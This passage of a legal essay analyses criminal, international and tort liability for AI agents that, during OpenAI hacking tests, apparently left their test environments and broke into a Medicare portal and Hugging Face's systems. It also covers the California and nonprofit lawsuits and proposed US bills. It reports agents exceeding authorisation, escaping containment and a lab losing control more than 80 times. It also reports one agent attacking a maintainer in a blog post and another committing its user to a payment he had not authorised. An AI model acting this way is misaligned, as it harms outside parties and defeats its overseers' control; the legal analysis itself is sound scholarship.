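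A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI avoided finding out what its agents would do. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, discusses wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The firm cites *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case in which a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires both believing that the fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

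According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI's staff received alerts before the intrusion and resumed the test after partial fixes. That looks more like a poor decision about a known risk than a refusal to find out, although internal messages might show otherwise. Wilful blindness can also only stand in for knowledge, but the basic offence requires intent.

Another offence in the Act, section 1030(a)(5)(B), covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a prosecutor could plausibly use it against a company that disabled a capable model's safeguards and tested its hacking skills with some connection to outside networks. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, because recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecutor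 would also have to prove damage, which the Act defines as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying a file may not qualify.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite are limited because both defendants meant their software to reach the computers it affected. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to crash anything, but an appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, and the law at the time did not require intent to cause damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), car owners sued over a remote software update that had unintended effects on their cars, and the court found that they had adequately alleged intent. Porsche had chosen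 to send the update to those cars, whereas no one has shown that OpenAI chose Hugging Face.

Because a company acts through people, a prosecutor would normally look for an employee with the required state of mind. In 1987 a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew about a customer's cash withdrawals. A prosecutor could use the same method to show that OpenAI as a whole understood the risk. This works less well for intent, because if no employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, there is no intent to add together.

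Alston & Bird expects the result to depend on what the user asked for. A user who tells an AI agent to hack someone has the necessary intent, and the agent is only a tool. If the instructions were broad or vague, the court might have to decide whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to make the user a knowing participant. Intent would be much harder to prove if nobody could reasonably have anticipated the break-in. Earlier warnings or disabled safety controls would help the prosecution.

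In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave the agent a broad research question, so the prosecutor would have to show that break-ins were a foreseeable way of answering it. The Hugging Face case looks worse for OpenAI because the company had asked for hacking and made the agents less likely to refuse. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, so a judge who treated a foreseeable break-in as intentional would be changing the offence.

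### The prospects of a prosecution

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case over Hugging Face would succeed. eNCA quotes him as saying that a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway. That definition is demanding, and close to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. The alerts at OpenAI would be strong evidence of recklessness as the Code defines it. Calo's prediction is still sound, because even proof of recklessness would not establish intentional access.

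Gabriel Weil compares the AI agent with a human employee. A human hacker at OpenAI would have had the required intent, and American law can hold a company criminally responsible for an offence that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. When an AI agent does the hacking, there may be no guilty employee whose offence the prosecutor can attribute to the company.

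Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard legislators wrote for humans, could limit hacking laws. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he recommended strict liability for AI developers. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that the recommendation was for serious physical injury or death, so it would not have covered either of OpenAI's intrusions.

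Ohm also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over an AI agent's cyberattack. The Act already allows civil claims, but only over a violation, so Congress would also need to change the rules on intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts disagree about whether to rely on the Act, consumer protection rules or new legislation.

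The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases under the existing Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It mentions "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a later crime. As Alston & Bird notes, the order does not expand the Act, so prosecutors still have to prove the same elements.

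Future defendants will find it harder to claim surprise. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some tests connected to the internet. By the end of September, Senator Josh Hawley was also citing attacks on the US Commerce and Education Departments, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Calo thinks foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now. Easier proof of foreseeability mainly helps negligence claims and, if a company ignores the pattern, recklessness claims.

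### The British and Australian statutes

A prosecutor would face similar trouble under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows that the intended access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer.

Suppose a company in London had run OpenAI's test. The engineer who started the agents caused a computer to perform a function and intended the agents to gain access to data. But the engineer had in mind access to the targets inside the test, which was authorised. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

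Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code contains a comparable offence. The accused must cause unauthorised access to restricted data, intend to cause it and know that it is unauthorised. Restricted data means data behind an access control system, so the public files on the Medicare portal would not count.

The Code's rules on corporate fault are more useful to a prosecutor. Under section 12.3, a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

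If OpenAI's teams had repeatedly seen AI agents get past access controls and treated it as a normal part of research, the culture rule would fit the Medicare case quite well. No employee would need to have intended this break-in. But prosecutors have rarely used the rule, and proving that such a culture existed would require a lot of internal evidence.

A prosecutor would also have to attribute the act itself to the company, which section 12.2 allows if an "employee, agent or officer" committed it. The prosecutor could argue that the software was OpenAI's agent, but would then have to win the dispute over agency law in a criminal trial. It would be safer to argue that the employees who launched the software caused the access themselves.

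### Intent and causation in the ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not mention intent, and international lawyers disagree about whether a state can use force by accident. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody was hurt. Pakistan protested that India had violated its airspace and demanded a joint investigation, but did not claim a right to respond in self-defence. Lawyers who think force requires intent can point to this restraint, but it is weak evidence because two nuclear powers had other reasons to avoid escalating.

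The International Court of Justice came close to the question in the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case. The United States had attacked Iranian oil installations, partly because a missile had hit an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The Court found that the United States had not proved an armed attack by Iran. It observed, among other things, that whoever fired the missile could not have aimed it at that particular ship, only programmed it to hit some target in the area.

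If an armed attack requires intent to hit a particular country, a government might benefit from releasing AI agents that choose their own targets. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected an intent requirement and looked only at scale and effects. They thought a spying operation could qualify as an armed attack if it unexpectedly caused serious damage in the target state. Their view suits AI agents better because under it a government gains nothing by giving vague instructions.

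It also creates a risk that a victim state might respond to a malfunction with force. The experts noted that any response must still be necessary and proportionate. If an AI agent causes a blackout by mistake and its government immediately shuts the agent down and apologises, force would hardly be necessary.

A claimant also has to show that the state's conduct caused the damage. Suppose military officers tell an AI agent to map another country's power grid, and the agent switches off a substation to learn how the grid reacts. The officers never decided to cut the power. In domestic law, another person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between a defendant and the harm. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and the officers sent it to make choices for them, so its decision seems a poor reason to break the chain.

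The state could argue instead that the blackout was too remote from its order, since hundreds of automated steps might separate the two. The Tallinn experts included directness among the factors they expected governments to weigh. A lawyer could reply that the steps took seconds and that interference with a grid is a foreseeable risk of exploring it.

### Self-defence based on a system's error

A state may also use force deliberately because an AI system wrongly reported an attack. The state's intent is then clear, and the legal question is whether an honest mistake excuses the use of force.

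In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards the ship, although the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. The United States claimed self-defence. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the Court had ruled on the mistake. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting liability.

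Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this does not cover a state that mistakenly believes it is under attack, and the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not list mistake among the excuses for a breach. In *Oil Platforms* the Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Some lawyers would still excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, as domestic law often does for individuals, because a government may have only minutes to decide.

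This more lenient rule could cover AI with little adjustment. It depends on what the officials believed, so a court would examine whether they had good reason to trust the system. It could consider how often the system had raised false alarms, how thoroughly it had been tested and whether other evidence supported the warning.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles. If a government let software fire back without that human check, a court might have no human belief to assess and could consider only whether the decision to automate was reasonable.

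The government might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. Under Article 23 of the Commission's articles, a state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct caused the situation, alone or with other factors, or if it accepted the risk. A government that gave an AI system control of weapons could hardly deny that it accepted the risk of errors.

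### Looking to the programmer's knowledge

A Singapore case shows how a court can apply a rule about knowledge when two programs deal with each other. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to trade cryptocurrencies on an exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system after changing some passwords. The exchange's software lost access to outside market prices, and most offers disappeared. The exchange then wrongly flagged some customers as no longer having enough collateral for their loans, and automatically bought the currency ether for them at whatever price was available.

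The available price was B2C2's fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether, which its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set for times when the software lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold ether at roughly 250 times that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price. Such a mistake can cancel a contract if the other party knew about it, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until it made the contracts. They considered whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had set it to exploit such a mistake. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won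 on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance, a British judge on the panel, dissented. He thought that a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not have kept the profit merely because no trader was watching.

The majority extended existing law without waiting for Parliament, by keeping the old requirement of knowledge and deciding whose knowledge counted. But the judges relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so Boonen had in effect decided in advance what it would do. Developers train AI agents instead of writing out each response, and nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to enter the Medicare portal. If a court looked only at what OpenAI knew when it trained the model, it would probably find no relevant knowledge.

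The majority's decision to consider knowledge up to the time of the contract is more useful. By analogy, a court could examine what OpenAI's managers knew when they resumed the test on 7 July, after two alerts. Their knowledge wouldn't prove the intent that American hacking law requires, but it would help in a civil case that depended on knowledge.

### Judging the AI agent by objective standards

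In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs create risks much as human agents do but lack intentions, so courts should judge their conduct by objective standards, which don't require finding a mental state. A court could ask whether the conduct was reasonable, or presume that the program intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible.

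Negligence law already holds a clumsy human driver to the same standard as everyone else. Defamation shows why Ayres and Balkin's proposal might be needed. In the United States, public figures who sue must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot falsely accuses one of them of a crime, there may be no state of mind to prove. Ayres and Balkin would focus on whether the company took reasonable precautions against false statements.

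California has enacted a narrower civil rule with a similar aim. Alston & Bird reports that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't escape liability solely because the system acted autonomously. A claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal mostly extends existing negligence law, because judges developed the standard of reasonable care and can adapt it. A legislature would need to write new law to apply the proposal to crimes that require intent. The US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that defendants intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Since a court cannot presume a human defendant's intent, it probably could not presume a program's intent in order to convict the company that ran it.

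### Using the AI agent's conduct as evidence

In *Operational Agency* (2026), Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Hanwen Chang propose instead treating the software's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. In their framework, the system's pursuit of a goal stands in for intent, its ability to predict results stands in for foresight, and its safety design is evidence of how much care people took. A diagram of causes and effects would then help a court divide responsibility between developers, companies that adapt or deploy the system, and users.

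The agents in the Hugging Face case pursued the test answers persistently and skillfully. A prosecutor could use logs of their conduct to investigate what OpenAI had trained them to do, which safeguards it had removed and what the staff saw in earlier runs. If staff had watched agents leave earlier tests and approved of it, the prosecutor could use the logs to infer what the staff wanted to happen next.

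Inferring a person's intent or knowledge from an AI agent's behavior would be the smallest change to existing law, because courts already infer what people were thinking from circumstantial evidence. But the inference can mislead. An agent may develop a way of reaching its goal that its developer did not want, so its persistence does not establish anyone's intent. A court also needs evidence, such as a message or a decision, that connects what the agent did to what a person knew. If the court accepted the agent's behavior in place of that evidence, it would be creating a new rule about fault.

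### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the statute. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Reports differ on whether they have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, senators will have to start again.

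The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set separate liability tests for operators and developers. As 葉 summarises it, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its AI agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

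If this summary follows the bill's wording, a court applying the operator test would have to decide what it means for software to be reckless, because recklessness normally describes a person who ignores a risk. Hawley's own description, as reported by Roll Call, avoids this problem by making users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms for reckless design. But "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence standards, and a prosecutor could prove negligence much more easily than reckless design.

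Under 葉's version, OpenAI could dispute little except its safeguards in a case like Hugging Face. It was the developer, and it knew that the agents could hack because it was testing that ability. Prosecutors would not have to prove that it wanted them to enter a particular company's systems. However, the new offences could not apply to the 2026 intrusions, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

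Several Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee put more weight on competition with China. Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Rick Scott argued similarly. President Trump has preferred voluntary promises, including a safety commitment that AI executives signed in September, which he called "morally binding". Murphy counters that hacking is a crime and that executives whose products commit it should be punished, possibly with prison.

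The legal objections begin with the capability test, which excludes hardly anyone because every developer of a leading model now knows that its model can find and exploit weaknesses. Liability would then depend on what safeguards are reasonable, and engineers could face prosecution over a standard nobody had spelled out in advance. Congress could reduce this problem by defining minimum safeguards or reserving prison for reckless conduct.

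Open-weight models are harder to fit into the bill, because users can remove the safeguards. If a developer must prevent that, it may have to stop publishing capable models. If it only has to include safeguards at release, the operator may be the only defendant when an AI agent hacks after someone removes them. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, because they think the models help defenders and make AI more transparent.

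The bill would create new law, since it would replace proof of an intentional break-in with proof that a developer took too little care. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would do much the same, and a court applying it would not have to decide what software can know.

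## Who pays for harm that nobody intended

Tort law deals mostly with accidents, so a victim can sue for compensation without proving that anyone meant to cause harm. Vicarious liability helps little while courts treat software as incapable of committing a wrong, so the victim of an AI agent has to sue a company for something the company itself did, made or chose to run. American law offers four main grounds: negligence, product liability, strict liability for dangerous activities, and public nuisance. They differ mainly in how much the victim must prove about the company's conduct.

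### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. An AI agent can make each of these harder to prove.

Foreseeability limits a company's liability in two ways. The company need only guard against risks it could reasonably have foreseen, and it pays only for harm that falls within those risks, a limit called proximate cause. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that AI agents make this limit hard to apply because neither the developer nor the user can predict the steps an agent will take. In one of Yao's examples, an AI agent submitted code to a software project, and when the volunteer who maintained the software rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom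 to write code and to blog, and had not read the post before it appeared.

Courts have long handled such surprises by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In 1958 post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned by a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen an explosion. On that approach, a company that tests hacking agents need only have been able to foresee that an agent might attack some outsider's computer, not that it would attack Hugging Face in particular.

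Yao accepts that this reasoning can establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can divide the blame between a developer and a user. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would check the agent's log for the point where it went beyond the task Heyneman had authorised, and for whether it asked him to approve the sponsorship. If it did not, the developer looks more careless than the user. Yao's method would depend more on good logs than on new law, because juries in most American states can already split responsibility by percentage.

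The claimant must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. An AI agent may behave differently when given the same task twice, so a harmless rerun with a safeguard switched on does not prove that the safeguard would have worked the first time. The company usually holds the model and the logs, so the claimant has to obtain them through the court.

Compensation also depends on the kind of harm. Negligence law readily compensates injury and damage to property, but generally not purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without either. In 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles began to leak. It leaked for almost four months and drove thousands of residents out of the area. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover in negligence, partly because it saw no workable way to limit who else could claim.

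An intrusion by an AI agent mostly causes this kind of loss. Hugging Face probably spent money on investigators and staff time, and its customers may have lost working hours. The customers are in much the same position as the businesses near the gas well. Hugging Face has a better claim because the agents entered its own systems, but it would still have to argue that an intrusion is damage to property. California's computer crime statute makes that argument unnecessary by letting a computer's owner recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. (It is unclear whether the 1972 Liability Convention for space objects covers the same kind of cost.) However, the statute requires knowing access, which brings back the problem of proving a state of mind.

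### How much care is reasonable

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. In the 1947 federal appeal, Judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Judges rarely do the arithmetic, but the formula shows who pays under a negligence rule. A company pays for harm it could have prevented at a lower cost than the expected loss, and victims bear the rest.

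In a hypothetical example, a company is about to test an AI agent that could cause outsiders a loss of $300 million. A safeguard that costs $2 million would cut the chance of that loss from 1% to 0.2%. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size, is $3 million without the safeguard and $0.6 million with it. The company can prevent $2.4 million of expected loss by spending $2 million, so omitting the safeguard is negligent.

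If the company omits the safeguard and the loss occurs, the victims must prove that the omission caused it. On these figures, the safeguard would have prevented four out of five such losses. A civil court needs only to find that the omission more likely than not caused the loss, so the company owes the full $300 million.

If the company installs the safeguard, it has taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the remaining $0.6 million of expected loss under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability. The table assumes that victims win every case the law entitles them to win.

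| Expected cost, in millions of dollars (invented figures) | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| To the company under negligence | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| To victims under negligence | 0 | 0.6 |
| To the company under strict liability | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| To victims under strict liability | 0 | 0 |

Installing the safeguard saves the company money under either rule, but the choice of rule can determine whether the test is worth running. If the test would earn the company $2.3 million before these costs, the company would make $0.3 million under negligence and lose $0.3 million under strict liability. Under negligence, the company can profit from a test whose total cost to everyone exceeds what the company earns from it, because other people bear part of the risk.

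No court will have numbers this precise. If the chance of loss without the safeguard were 0.8% instead of 1%, the safeguard would prevent only $1.8 million of expected loss, and leaving it out would be reasonable. A negligence case could depend on a difference of 0.2 percentage points that only the company's engineers were able to estimate. Strict liability avoids that dispute, although the victims still have to prove that the company's agent caused the loss.

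### Product liability

Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, including injuries to bystanders. Lawyers recognize three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its design; design defects; and inadequate warnings. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so a claim about an AI agent will usually concern its design or its warnings.

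Many American courts require a claimant who alleges a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence even though the liability is nominally strict. This is hard to show for an AI agent that does a million tasks well and one disastrously, because retraining the model to prevent that failure might cause others. In California, since a 1978 case about a forklift-like loader, a claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

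American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Claimants now often plead several grounds together. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists strict product liability for design defects and failure to warn, along with several forms of negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. Both cases concern a chatbot that millions of people use. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were working for OpenAI's own researchers, and product liability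 generally does not apply to something a company has not yet supplied to anyone.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly settles that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a directive from 1985. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates or by their failure to supply security updates.

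The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers will find this defence harder to use for a type of failure that laboratories have already reported.

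Under the directive, people can claim compensation but companies cannot. A person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. If a family's AI assistant deleted their photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. Hugging Face could not claim for an intrusion into its servers. The directive also would not cover an agent still inside its developer's laboratory, because the agent is not yet on the market.

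In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have helped more kinds of victim, including companies, bring claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts would in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. Claimants could also have asked for evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A European company hacked by someone else's AI agent therefore has to rely on national law, which varies considerably between countries.

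### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Common law courts have imposed strict liability for some dangerous activities since the nineteenth century. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner in Lancashire hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives.

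Under the American Law Institute's modern summary, strict liability applies to an activity only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Driving kills many people, but nearly everybody does it, so drivers are liable only for negligence. Ordinary AI agents that book flights and write code would probably meet neither condition. Testing how well an AI agent can hack is much less common, but a break-in that only exposes data does no physical harm.

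A lawsuit over a chemical spill near Chicago suggests how a court might approach the first condition. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked about 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, and the clean-up cost the railway nearly $1 million. The railway sued the chemical's shipper, but in 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that tank cars leak because somebody has maintained or handled them carelessly, so negligence law could deal with the problem.

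By the same reasoning, evidence that OpenAI ran a badly designed test supports a negligence claim and weakens the case for strict liability. Strict liability fits better if even a careful laboratory cannot contain its agents. Four nonprofits made that claim in November 2026 in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which alleges that there is no reliable way to control the AI systems of the defendants, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that the companies know it. The nonprofits are asking only for an injunction under a consumer protection statute, so they may never have to prove this claim to establish strict liability.

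### Public nuisance and California's suit

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health, safety or the use of a road. A state can sue to have it stopped or cleaned up without showing that the state itself suffered a loss. This avoids the problem of economic loss and the need to find an individual victim willing to sue.

Courts disagree about how far to extend public nuisance law. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it thought nuisance law should not cover the marketing of products. California's version also depends on what the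 defendant knew, so it is not strict liability.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It was apparently the first US state to sue over the Hugging Face incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test, and misled the public about how safely it worked. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents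 more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It is unclear how a court would count violations, and counting each hacked computer would give a very different total from counting each misled customer. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face might receive nothing even if California wins completely.

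OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that an OpenAI spokesperson also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. OpenAI could use the new safeguards to argue that no nuisance remains to abate.

A laboratory accused of negligence would have a poor defence in saying that other laboratories also have trouble controlling their agents. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If every laboratory has the same trouble, the danger is also easier to foresee.

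### The nonprofit suit of September 2026

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, had sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to. The complaint says that OpenAI's staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also argues that making outsiders bear the costs of unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice. That argument looks more promising, because a practice can be unfair even if nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were in Hugging Face's systems.

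LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, including by OpenAI's agents, but not damages. Enforcing such an order would be unusual, because OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction would give the whole industry a reason to change how it develops AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

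Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST must show that the incident injured LASST itself. The group says its staff took dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in the case of a doctors' association that had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work. Whitmer told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not, and hinted at "structural reasons" why it had not. A company may prefer not to sue a large business that it expects to keep working with.

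No court appears to have ruled on either suit by early December 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems and that the tests ran without some of its usual safeguards against hacking. The claims about whether the attack was foreseeable, what managers knew and whether the company misled anyone are still unproven.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy and took effect on 1 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's text, under which "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

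The law does less than this sentence suggests, because it expressly preserves the defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI could not argue that it is not liable because the agents chose Hugging Face themselves, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen that choice. In practice, a lawyer might use much of the same evidence for both arguments. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI may dispute whether LASST's lost staff time counts as harm that the AI caused.

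The law prevents a court from treating an AI agent's decision as the act of an independent wrongdoer that breaks the chain of causation. It doesn't make anyone strictly liable and, as Yao points out, it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the developer, the user and the system's design.

Congress may take up the subject too. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers. A statute could do this by lowering the standard of fault, shifting the burden of proof or covering purely economic loss. Only the last change would help the customers of a hacked company much.

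### The argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, made the fullest case for strict liability in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic risk from AI. Weil thinks training and deploying the most advanced AI systems should count as abnormally dangerous activities. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every precaution a court would think of and still impose a large risk on outsiders. In a negligence case, a court usually considers whether the developer failed to take a particular precaution. It is unlikely to decide that the developer should have spent three more years on safety research, or should not have built the system. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would consider those options itself.

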